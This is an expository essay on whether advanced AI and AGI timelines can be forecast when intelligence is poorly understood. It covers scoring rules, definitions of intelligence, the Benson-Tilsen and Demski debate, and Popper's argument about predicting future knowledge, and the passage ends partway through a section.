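# Can advanced AI be forecast while intelligence is poorly understood?

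## What an AI forecast claims and how it is judged

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence will be able to do, when it will reach particular milestones and how it will change the world. The milestone that gets the most attention is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. Forecasts of how long AGI will take are called timelines.

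People disagree about whether to trust such forecasts. Sceptics say that nobody has a scientific account of what intelligence is, how it works or how to measure progress towards it, and that the timing of inventions is hard to predict even when the science behind them is clear. They therefore regard any date for AGI as a guess. The essay *Against AGI Timelines* draws the same lesson from the history of technology: "you can't time things like this." Forecasters answer that people can measure something without having a theory of it. Computing power, investment and test scores have grown fairly steadily for years, and a steady trend is evidence about next year even if nobody can explain it. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* goes further and argues that extrapolating from today's models may work even if AGI needs a different kind of system.

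Some forecasts in this debate are decades older than today's AI systems. By the end of 2026, AI systems had proved that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up" under an outside force (the forced Navier–Stokes problem) and had moved a 500,000-line program into a new programming language in under two weeks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists both among other feats. But when Hong tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, none met its standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier Anthropic model on tasks with checkable answers, but thinks the model probably cannot fully automate AI research and development.

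### Capability, timing and outcome

An AI forecast can be a prediction of a measured score, the date of a milestone, or what advanced AI will do to the world. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) have recently made all three kinds. The panel regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with top records in forecasting tournaments, usually on political and economic questions.

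The panel's capability forecast is about METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the best horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, 18 minutes below the experts' median forecast. Forecasts like this are easy to check as long as the measurements are reliable, but that can no longer be assumed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities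 are also getting harder to measure.

For its timing forecast, the panel used a stricter definition of AGI than most. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The forecast comes true when more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, a median year of 2050.

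The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, and the experts left a 20% chance that it does not. Multiplying the 80% chance that it arrives by the 50% chance that it does so by 2050 gives an overall chance of roughly 40% by that year. The figure is approximate because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person. The experts' 75% year, again assuming arrival, was 2065, which gives an overall chance of about 60% by then. The overall chance therefore passes one half between 2050 and 2065.

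The panel's next survey included an outcome forecast, the chance that AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median forecasts of 62% from experts, 70% from superforecasters and 35% from the public. Such an event does not require AGI, but outcome forecasts still depend on capability forecasts. The experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. The benefits they expect also depend on the pace of progress. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, on a later survey of the same panel, links a ten-year jump in life expectancy to rapid progress.

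When people confuse different kinds of forecast, they argue over predictions that don't conflict. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) imagine a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right, because the computer scientist means the first system with the capability, perhaps one not yet released by the company that built it, while the economist means a visible change in the labour market.

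### What the probability states

A probability that AGI will arrive by a given year is a degree of belief, because history can't be rerun to count how often it happens. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If he means the 25%, he should be about as willing to bet on AGI by 2027 as on drawing a heart from a shuffled pack.

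Beliefs of this kind need a starting point, and a common choice is a base rate, which is how often an event has happened within a reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar. For example, the October 2026 edition of the annual State of AI Report, by the investor Nathan Benaich, made nine predictions for the next twelve months, the last of which was "AGI 2027". A reader with no opinion about AI could start from how the report's predictions usually turn out. Benaich grades them himself, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), reports that in the latest grading, two of ten predictions were right, five partly right and three wrong. The base rate is therefore 20% if only fully right predictions count and 70% if partly right ones count too. This calculation is simple, and nearly all the disagreement is about which cases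 belong in the reference class. A critic could reject this class because most one-year predictions are more modest than "AGI 2027", and use past announcements that human-level AI was close instead.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events a forecaster gives an 80% chance, about 80% should happen. Checking this requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Someone who gives the local average chance of rain every day will be well calibrated, but their forecasts won't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

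### Two ways to score a forecast

A scoring rule rewards both calibration and the willingness to move away from the average. The most common is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Write $p$ for the stated probability, and let $o$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is

$$(p - o)^2,$$

averaged over all the forecasts. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The logarithmic score is $-\ln p$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it does not; again lower is better, but there is no upper limit. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ on the Brier rule and $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$ on the logarithmic one.

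| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 2.3% | 0.95 | 0.00 | 3.77 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 6.91 | 0.00 |

Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is $q$ but announces $p$. The expected Brier score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$. Its slope with respect to $p$ is $2(p-q)$, so it reaches its minimum at $p = q$, and announcing any other number makes the expected score worse. The logarithmic rule has the same property.

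Even good forecasters do not score zero. If a forecaster gives each of ten events an 80% chance and eight happen, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but their average Brier score is $0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.16$. This beats the 0.25 that someone would score by saying 50% every time, and the difference reflects forecasting skill.

The table's 2.3% is a real forecast, recounted in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Superforecasters gave that probability to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did so in July 2025. One such miss does not prove bad calibration, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. Had the superforecasters said 0.1%, their Brier score would hardly have changed, but their logarithmic score would have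 nearly doubled. The logarithmic score is therefore useful to anyone who cares about the difference between "very unlikely" and "practically impossible", including people who worry about catastrophes.

Researchers can also use scores to compare human and AI forecasters. The institute behind LEAP runs a forecasting test called ForecastBench, and in July 2026 it published a post titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

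### Three different complaints

Critics who call AI forecasts worthless may mean that a forecast is imprecise, that it is no better than guessing, or that the forecaster cannot justify it to someone who doubts it. A forecast can have any one of these faults without the others.

"AGI 2027" is imprecise. As Lee points out, the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody can say what would make the forecast false. LEAP's experts used a strict definition and gave a median of 2050, but we can't tell how much of the 23-year gap comes from different definitions rather than different expectations about the future. The wording of a question can change the forecast a great deal. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues note in discussing the survey that the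 later milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability. A written definition and a rule for deciding the outcome would make a forecast precise, and neither requires a theory of intelligence. They would only partly resolve disagreement, though. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions after they have settled on definitions.

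A precise forecast may still be no better than guessing. To test that, a critic has to choose a guess to compare it with, such as 50% on everything or a base rate, which is usually much harder to beat, and then wait for the outcome. LEAP's time-horizon forecast comes due at the end of 2026, but its AGI forecast may take decades to resolve. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and warn that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events. Forecasters of AGI therefore have no record of success at that task, and critics cannot yet use scores to show that today's AGI dates are mere guesses.

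The complaint about justification is the easiest to mistake for the others. One example comes from the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, which publishes a detailed mathematical model of AI progress. The model gives a 70% chance that an "automated coder" will exist by January 2030, meaning AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. One of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, thought this felt too confident and cut it to 60%. He gave reasons, such as unknown factors that the model leaves out, but he did not calculate the ten-point cut from them, so a doubter cannot check its size.

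Yet the cut may well be an improvement. If the coder arrives in time, 70% earns a Brier score of 0.09 and 60% earns 0.16; if it does not, the scores are 0.49 and 0.36. Working out where the two break even shows that the lower number is the better one to state whenever the true chance is below 65%. Whether it is below 65% has nothing to do with how well Halstead can argue for it. (The forecast also assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-imposed slowdown would leave it without a result.)

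A commenter on *Against AGI Timelines* defends stating probabilities on thin evidence. The commenter argues that no timeline is the default, so departing from one doesn't require special confidence, and that the case for long timelines is as sketchy as the case for short ones. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats "not soon" as the neutral position, but it isn't a reason to accept any particular number. A government that has to spend money based on someone else's 80% is entitled to ask for more than the forecaster's sincere belief in it.

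### Why intelligence has no agreed definition

LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out the word "intelligence", with good reason. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, examines six candidate definitions, including IQ scores, problem solving and predictive ability, and observes that none is widely accepted. Agreement is difficult partly because no definition is simply correct. Chen follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that when scientists replace a vague everyday word with an exact concept, the replacement can only be more or less satisfactory for a purpose. Zoologists, for example, adopted a concept of fish that excludes whales because it served zoology better. Similarly, a definition of intelligence that suits comparing schoolchildren may be of little use for comparing a person with a machine.

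Two definitions from AI research pull in different directions. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as success across many environments. Their measure adds up how well an agent $\pi$ does in every environment $\mu$ that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. No computer can calculate the sum exactly. François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), objected to measuring skill, because a developer can produce it by supplying enough practice data. He defined intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, meaning how much ability a system gains on unfamiliar tasks, given what its makers built in and how much experience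 it has had.

A system might do every common office task well, but only after training on millions of examples of each. Legg and Hutter's measure would count this performance regardless of how the system achieved it, while Chollet's would give it a lower score because it needed so many examples. A forecast of "human-level intelligence by 2035" could therefore come true under one definition and fail under the other, even if everyone agreed on the facts.

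A formal definition of intelligence does not tell us when advanced AI will arrive either. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues including Legg and Hutter, describes the theoretical end point of machine intelligence as well understood but AI progress as notoriously difficult to predict. Its outlook for the coming decade is based on growth in computing power, investment and algorithmic efficiency.

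## The argument from the missing theory of intelligence

The argument from missing theory holds that nobody can reliably forecast AI because nobody has a theory of which ingredients produce general intelligence and how much of each is enough. Working out how close anyone is to building an intelligent system would require such a theory, not just a definition of intelligence.

Ben Landau-Taylor's essay *Against AGI Timelines* is a blunt version. Landau-Taylor accepts that people sometimes work out what a machine could do long before anyone builds it. Early writers on spaceflight got some things right, though they also designed many craft that nobody has built. With AGI, he asks whether the training methods of the time would be enough if developers used much more computing power, and he rejects the reasoning that AGI must be close because a forecaster can't think of any obstacles. He finds the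 arguments for long timelines just as weak. In steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. To say when AGI will arrive, a forecaster must know how far today's systems are from it.
2. Only a theory of intelligence could reveal that distance.
3. Nobody has such a theory.
4. Therefore nobody can say when AGI will arrive.

### Benson-Tilsen's version and Demski's replies

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen reaches a milder conclusion in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written dialogue with Abram Demski, who put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 60%. Both think AI could kill everyone. They are arguing about a system more powerful than AGI as most people define it, one that could do almost anything better than humans and keep improving itself.

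| Benson-Tilsen's step | Demski's reply |
|---|---|
| General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas. | He agrees, but expects the ideas to be easier to find. |
| Computers don't contain these ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge. Before looking at any evidence, we should therefore think general intelligence is a long way off. | A bridge becomes much more likely once people are trying to build one. By the same reasoning, bridges would always have been a long way off. |
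| There is no strong evidence that researchers already have all or most of the ideas. | He can talk to his computer as he would to a person, which looks like strong evidence. |
| We should therefore hold a fairly uninformed view, leaning somewhat towards earlier dates. That means spreading the probability over many years, which makes for long timelines. | Much of the probability belongs before about 2030, because spending on computing power can't keep growing at its present rate for much longer. |

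Demski is right about the bridge comparison. It shows that complicated structures don't arise by chance, but not how long engineers take to build them once they try. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the evidence. Before chatbots, many people would have taken fluent conversation as a sign of general intelligence. Benson-Tilsen thinks people should draw two lessons from chatbots but usually draw only the first, that developers have built something surprisingly general. The second, which he calls the "missing update", is that conversation takes less general intelligence than people supposed. Demski partly agrees, and says he had expected this much fluency to come with more understanding. But he concludes that AI advances in small steps, with less need for once-a-century insights than he had thought.

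Someone at a live debate between Benson-Tilsen and Demski argued for theory in a different way. Demski can suggest a way around each shortcoming of language models that Benson-Tilsen names, but he should expect more that nobody has named yet. Anyone who expects superintelligence soon therefore needs a systematic understanding of intelligence, or they are just playing whack-a-mole. Demski replies that AI developers can keep tackling shortcomings one at a time for as long as they like, because they can try again when they fail. They also need to fix only enough of them for AI to take over the research. This is a good answer to the claim that people can't build AGI without a theory, but it is less help to a forecaster, who needs to know how many shortcomings remain.

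### What a theory would supply

A driver who knows the car's position and speed still can't work out an arrival time without knowing the destination. AI forecasters have the same problem. They know today's test scores and how fast the scores are rising, but not what score would amount to AGI. Suppose a score doubles every $d$ years, today's level is $c$ and AGI needs level $L$. The wait is then

$$t = d \log_2 \frac{L}{c}.$$

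If the score doubles once a year and AGI needs somewhere between 8 and 8,000 times today's level, the wait is between 3 and 13 years. Because the growth is exponential, a thousandfold uncertainty about the required level becomes only a ten-year uncertainty about the date. This estimate holds only if growth continues, the score measures the right thing and the required level lies within that range. But sceptics who say the required level is unknown can't rule out that it is close.

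Estimates of the distance to human-level AI also tend to grow as AI advances. *The AI Progress Paradox*, on the blog Second Thoughts, describes how people have learned from each success, from recognising images to passing the bar exam, that human-level AI involves more than they thought. Self-driving cars followed this pattern, with rapid early progress and many predictions that proved far too optimistic.

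Spaceflight shows what a theory can do. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, an example that Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* uses to defend this kind of reasoning. No rocket reached space for another four decades. Tsiolkovsky's equation gives the speed $\Delta v$ that a rocket gains from its exhaust speed $v_e$, its mass with fuel $m_0$ and its mass without fuel $m_1$:

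$$\Delta v = v_e \ln \frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

A rocket needs a speed of about 7.9 kilometres per second to stay in low orbit. If its exhaust speed is 4 kilometres per second, it must weigh $e^{7.9/4} \approx 7.2$ times as much fuelled as empty, before allowing for gravity and air resistance. Engineers could calculate exactly how far their rockets were from meeting this requirement, but not the year of the first spaceflight, which also depended on money, materials and a world war. With a theory of intelligence, forecasters would likewise know how far current systems are from AGI, but they would still have to estimate how fast people will make progress.

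The rocket equation also shows which ingredients are enough. For AGI, people have only lists of what might be missing. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* names six problems, including continual learning, hierarchical planning and reliability, and argues that the time to AGI is the time it takes to solve them. Nobody can show that all six are necessary or that solving them would be enough. Benson-Tilsen's earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, argues that AGI will come from combining significant ideas about intelligence, such as search and probability distributions, and claims, though not very strongly, that people don't have enough of them yet. In the dialogue he says he would trust a confident forecast from someone who could do for intelligence what engineers do for bridges when they calculate that the structure will bear the load.

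A theory would also show where a trend has to break. Demski compares AI progress to water rising exponentially against a dam. The water is now several feet deep, so it is reasonable to worry that it will soon spill over. Benson-Tilsen answers that the recent rise came from opening another dam upstream, the supply of human-written text, and that this dam is now fully open. He adds that if the number of horses pulling a carriage has doubled three times, from one to eight, it doesn't follow that horses will soon be towing skyscrapers. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but through other technologies.

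Demski does have a rough theory of where the limits are. A model that only imitates human writing can't do better than the people who wrote it. Training it on people's ratings of its answers raises the limit to the best work that people can recognise. Training it on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, raises the limit again to whatever can be checked, which may be far above human level. This is a good reason to doubt that progress will stop at human level. But the theory only describes what training could achieve at best, and Demski admits that models may fall well short.

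### What deep learning theory can predict

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, does have some theory. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) examines how much researchers can predict before they run an experiment. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, observes that a neural network consists entirely of mathematics and code, so researchers could in principle analyse it completely. In practice, a network may have trillions of adjustable numbers and learn from messy data, which makes it too complicated to analyse. Researchers mostly make progress by trying things and keeping what works.

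Some predictions do work. Scaling laws, which are formulas derived from observation that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and computation, let developers estimate a large model's final error before training it. Theorists have also worked out how to adjust the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each training step, as the model grows. They did this by studying networks of infinite width, which are simpler to analyse. Researchers can also be fairly sure that a model retrained on new data will get worse at some of what it was trained to do before.

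They are much worse at predicting when a model will be reliable. According to Nguyen, no general method exists for telling in advance whether an input is too different from the training data for the model to handle. No one can fully predict which tiny changes to an image will make a model misidentify it, either. Physicists can predict how gravity will act on the Moon because it works the same way there as on Earth. AGI forecasts are nearly all about conditions that nobody has observed yet, so forecasters would most like theory to help with predictions about new conditions.

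Low prediction error isn't the same as a useful ability, either. In the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AI Progress, Chimps, Memes, and Markets*, Leahy, who founded the AI safety company Conjecture, complains that no theory predicts at what size a model will learn a particular task. The problem may be less serious than it looks. Sarma and colleagues cite research by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo on abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Some of these abilities turn out to improve smoothly when researchers measure the probability the model assigns to the right answer, instead of marking each answer right or wrong. A smooth trend is easier to extend.

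Theory has also misled people about deep learning. Classical statistics suggested that very large models would do worse on new data than simpler ones, and that the usual training method would get stuck on poor solutions. Nguyen notes that neither happened with large networks. Anyone who relied on textbook theory in the early 2010s would have bet against the approach that led to today's AI. A forecaster without a theory would have avoided that mistake by noticing that bigger networks kept doing better. The argument from missing theory is about a correct theory of intelligence, but nobody can know in advance which theory is correct.

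### Evidence without an agreed standard

Without a theory of intelligence, people can disagree about what the same result shows. Demski cites an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed computer function. The model could sometimes write out the function's code, which it had never seen. Demski takes this as a sign that models are a little creative. Benson-Tilsen thinks the model merely attached a label to concepts it already had, and that forming new concepts is the important part. They agree about what the model did but have no accepted test of whether it was creative.

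The same thing happens with whole systems. Nguyen recounts that one team of researchers judged that GPT-4 could reasonably be called an early form of AGI, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun said current systems weren't as smart as a house cat. Nguyen thinks such people are paying attention to different parts of intelligence, such as performance or reasoning. Fisher and Severini (2025) go further in *Making AI Inevitable*. They argue that prominent disputes over whether AGI will transform society are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, rather than factual disagreements about AI itself.

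That may be too pessimistic, since some of these disputes involve factual questions. Sarma and colleagues divide the dispute over today's methods into two questions, whether the present trend will continue and whether it is "pointed at the right destination". They suggest watching how models that cost $10 billion or more to train handle unfamiliar problems. But they also say that nobody has worked out how to design tests that distinguish real generalisation from sophisticated copying. Without such tests, the field doesn't yet have a shared standard of evidence for its central question.

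Benson-Tilsen made some predictions that others can check. He said in 2025 that language models probably wouldn't do any of three things in the next few years:

- invent many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as those of human mathematicians
- do insightful science on their own
- match the models of the time with 300 times less training data (he later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times)

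The prediction about science already looks wrong, since AI systems have proved that the forced Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. The prediction about concepts is harder to judge, because solving a problem that people have posed differs from inventing a new idea, and somebody has to decide which ideas are interesting.

The proof also weakens the case that current methods lack important ideas. Benson-Tilsen had cited poor performance on new problems as a reason to think so, and Demski had agreed that performance was poor, having found that models' proofs of new theorems usually contained a basic logical error. That evidence is now out of date. Ideas may still be missing, but anyone who thinks so has to explain how AI produced the proof without them.

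### Prediction before explanation

The claim that forecasting needs a theory is false as a general rule. People have often predicted things well before they could explain them.

Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses some two thousand years before Newton explained the Moon's motion. They found from centuries of records that similar eclipses return after 223 lunar months, or about 18 years and 11 days. Eclipses repeat at this interval because a lunar eclipse requires a full Moon near the plane of the Earth's orbit, and the two cycles involved line up again to within an hour. Full Moons are 29.5306 days apart on average, so 223 lunar months last 6,585.32 days. The Moon crosses the plane in the same direction every 27.2122 days, and 242 of these intervals last 6,585.35 days. The Babylonians needed only the count of 223 months to make their predictions. Their method was much less useful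 for solar eclipses, because they could say when one was possible but not whether it would be visible from Babylon.

Life insurers also began by predicting deaths they couldn't explain. In 1693 Edmond Halley published a table of survival by age, based on births and deaths in the city of Breslau. Of every 445 people alive at 40, his table had 377 still alive at 47, so he gave odds of 377 to 68, or about 5½ to 1, that a forty-year-old would live another seven years. Doctors wouldn't have a germ theory of disease for well over a century. Halley couldn't say who would die or why, but a company didn't need that information to sell annuities to thousands of people.

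Both examples are about things that nobody was trying to change. Plant breeding is closer to AI, because breeders try to improve something they don't fully understand. In 1896, four years before biologists rediscovered Mendel's laws of inheritance, researchers at the University of Illinois began selecting maize for oil. Each generation, they planted seed from the oiliest ears. The oil content started at just under 5% and passed 20% within about a hundred generations, far beyond anything in the original crop. In another line, they selected for low oil, and the content fell almost to zero.

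These forecasts worked because the process was stable or changed slowly, it had repeated many times, and people were measuring what they wanted to predict. A forecast fails when one of these conditions fails. A plague or a new medicine makes a life table wrong, and farmers could not have used records of maize yields to predict when the tractor would arrive.

### Which conditions AI meets

| Forecast | Is the process stable? | Past repetitions | Does the measurement capture what people care about? |
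|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar eclipses | Yes | Centuries of records | Yes |
| Deaths at a given age | Mostly | Thousands of lives | Yes |
| Oil content of maize | Yes, until it nears a limit | Dozens of generations | Yes |
| Next year's AI test scores | Partly | Many models and tests | Partly |
| The date of AGI | Unknown | None | No agreed measure exists |

AI progress is less stable than its smooth curves suggest. Demski points to two major changes of method in recent years. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained on human ratings as well as on text, and in September 2024 came the first "reasoning" models, trained on problems with checkable answers. He takes these changes as a reason for confidence, because developers found a new method when the old one was running out. Benson-Tilsen agrees that technology often advances this way, with a new idea taking over from an exhausted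 one, but sees no reason why the next idea should arrive on schedule. (Whether anyone can predict discoveries is a separate question with its own history.)

The number of past cases a forecaster can use depends on what they are forecasting. Developers have trained many models and tested them on thousands of questions, so forecasters of test scores have plenty to work from. AGI has never arrived, so its forecasters have to use other inventions as their reference class.

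Measurement is the weakest point even for short-term forecasts. Nguyen describes image classifiers that recognised cows much better on grass than on a beach, because they had partly learned to recognise grass. A test with only ordinary farm photographs would have missed this. Benson-Tilsen objects more broadly that a good test needs short, similar tasks with clear right answers, so it tends to leave out the long, original thinking he cares about most. This is a serious objection to predicting AGI dates from test scores, but a weaker one to predicting the scores themselves or performance on a task that the test closely resembles.

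### No better than guessing, or just uncertain?

The argument from missing theory can lead to a strong conclusion, that no AI forecast is better than guessing, or to a weak one, that AI forecasts should cover a wide range of possibilities. Landau-Taylor's claim that "you can't time things like this" is close to the strong conclusion. Benson-Tilsen argues for the weak one.

The strong conclusion is wrong about capability forecasts. People can predict a model's final error before training it, without a theory of intelligence. Predictions of what models will be able to do are less exact but not arbitrary. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most underestimated it, though AI experts were closer than superforecasters or the public. This ranking is weak evidence that the experts understood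 AI better, because all the forecasts were scored against the same burst of progress, and more optimistic forecasters would have done better whether or not they understood AI.

The premises don't establish the strong conclusion for the date of AGI either. They show that nobody can calculate the distance to AGI, but some evidence about timing doesn't depend on how intelligence works. Demski argues, for example, that if each new generation of models needs about ten times as much computation as the last, then by around 2030 the next one would cost trillions of dollars and strain the electricity supply. Growth would have to slow, and the chance of AGI in any given year would fall. Benson-Tilsen finds it odd to concentrate so much probability in a few years, and asks why the missing ingredient should be a little more computation rather than a little or a lot more algorithmic work. This is a fair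 challenge to Demski's 60%. But even someone who gives AGI a much lower chance should expect progress to depend partly on money and electricity, and can forecast those without a theory of intelligence.

The premises support wide forecasts, but they don't show how wide or where the middle should be. Suppose someone knows only that AGI will arrive within a century or so. If they spread the probability evenly over the next 100 years, they give AGI a 5% chance of arriving in the first five. If they instead give each doubling of the wait the same probability (one to two years, two to four, and so on up to 128), that chance is about 33%. Both forecasts are wide, and both could pass for an uninformed view. Benson-Tilsen's step from "uninformed" to "long" therefore needs an extra assumption about how to spread the probability.

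Benson-Tilsen gives less than a 4% chance that the kind of work OpenAI and similar companies are doing will lead to AGI by 2030, largely because he thinks they aren't working on the ideas that matter. His estimate therefore depends on a substantial claim about what intelligence requires, not only on the lack of a theory. He has no more of a theory to support that claim than Demski has to support his 60%. If the lack of a theory makes Demski overconfident, it should also make Benson-Tilsen less sure that the companies are on the wrong track.

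Forecasters who have followed AI closely for years still disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 discussion hosted by Patel (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs better than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, and Ege Erdil put it at around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he still takes seriously the possibility that AI will overtake every human expert within about two years.

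## Whether future discoveries can be predicted

Even a forecaster with a good theory of intelligence would struggle to predict when AGI will arrive if building it takes ideas nobody has had yet. Some philosophers think this difficulty is logical, so no amount of data or skill could remove it.

### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper (1957) gave the best-known version in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. By historicism he meant the belief that social scientists can find laws of history and use them to foretell its course, as Marxists claimed to do. His argument has five steps:

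1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. There can therefore be no theory of history that supports predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. Historicists are therefore attempting something impossible.

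*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because the population was growing and resources were finite. Malthus couldn't have known what people would later learn about producing food and controlling population.

The argument depends almost entirely on its second step. Popper defends this step briefly by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." Anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. He also gave a longer proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, because it would get the answer only after the event. He extended this proof to whole societies of predictors.

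People can sometimes predict when an answer will come without knowing what it will be. A computer calculating the trillionth digit of pi can't print the digit before it has done the work, but its operators may know to within an hour when it will finish. They can predict this because they understand the method. Researchers looking for a new idea lack that understanding.

Popper thought some social prediction was possible. Economists, for example, can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. His argument covers historical events only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them, and AGI is plainly such an event.

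Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper made the second step true by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever nobody knows yet, then nobody knows it, but this doesn't prove that there will be any. This is logically correct, though hardly anyone doubts that there will be new discoveries. The article also mentions, but doesn't pursue, a more damaging reply, which is that some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build one.

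### Deutsch on prediction and prophecy

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a follower of Popper, calls a conclusion a prediction if it comes from a good explanation, and a prophecy if it claims to know what nobody can know yet. In Joe Walker's interview *Against Bayesianism*, he gives the example of someone in 1900 forecasting how people would produce energy. Physicists had only just discovered radioactivity, so the forecaster would have left out nuclear power. Even if someone had told them about it, they would probably have gone wrong, perhaps by predicting that nuclear power would replace fossil fuels and so prevent global warming, without foreseeing an environmental movement that opposed it.

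Deutsch argued in his 2012 essay "Creative Blocks" that AGI must be possible, because a general-purpose computer can in principle simulate any physical process, including those in a brain. But he thought the people who called AGI imminent were as mistaken as those who called it impossible. He believed the field had made no progress in six decades because nobody could explain how a mind creates new explanations. He wrote that a single idea might be enough, but that it would have to be one of the best ideas anyone has ever had. Deutsch's claim that AGI is possible is therefore a prediction in his terms, while giving a date for its arrival, such as 2035, is prophecy.

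In *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, a commenter disputes the claim of no progress and points to methods for reasoning with probabilities. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch has since agreed, when asked by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he would be convinced by a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. The choice of problem matters because people had already posed the Navier–Stokes problem when AI systems solved it.

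Other writers have applied the argument to current forecasts. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* uses it against *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, and concludes that forecasting the growth of knowledge is "impossible in principle", however mathematical the forecast looks.

### What a discovery is and when it comes

That conclusion is stronger than Popper's reasoning can support. The same is true of Deutsch's claim, which Zender quotes in *The Unknowable Future*, that where new knowledge will make a significant difference, no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome". Popper found a contradiction in stating a discovery before anyone has made it, but giving a probability for its date isn't contradictory, because that doesn't reveal what the discovery is.

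Suppose major discoveries in some field arrive at random, at a steady average rate of $\lambda$ per year. The chance of at least one in the next $t$ years is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}.$$

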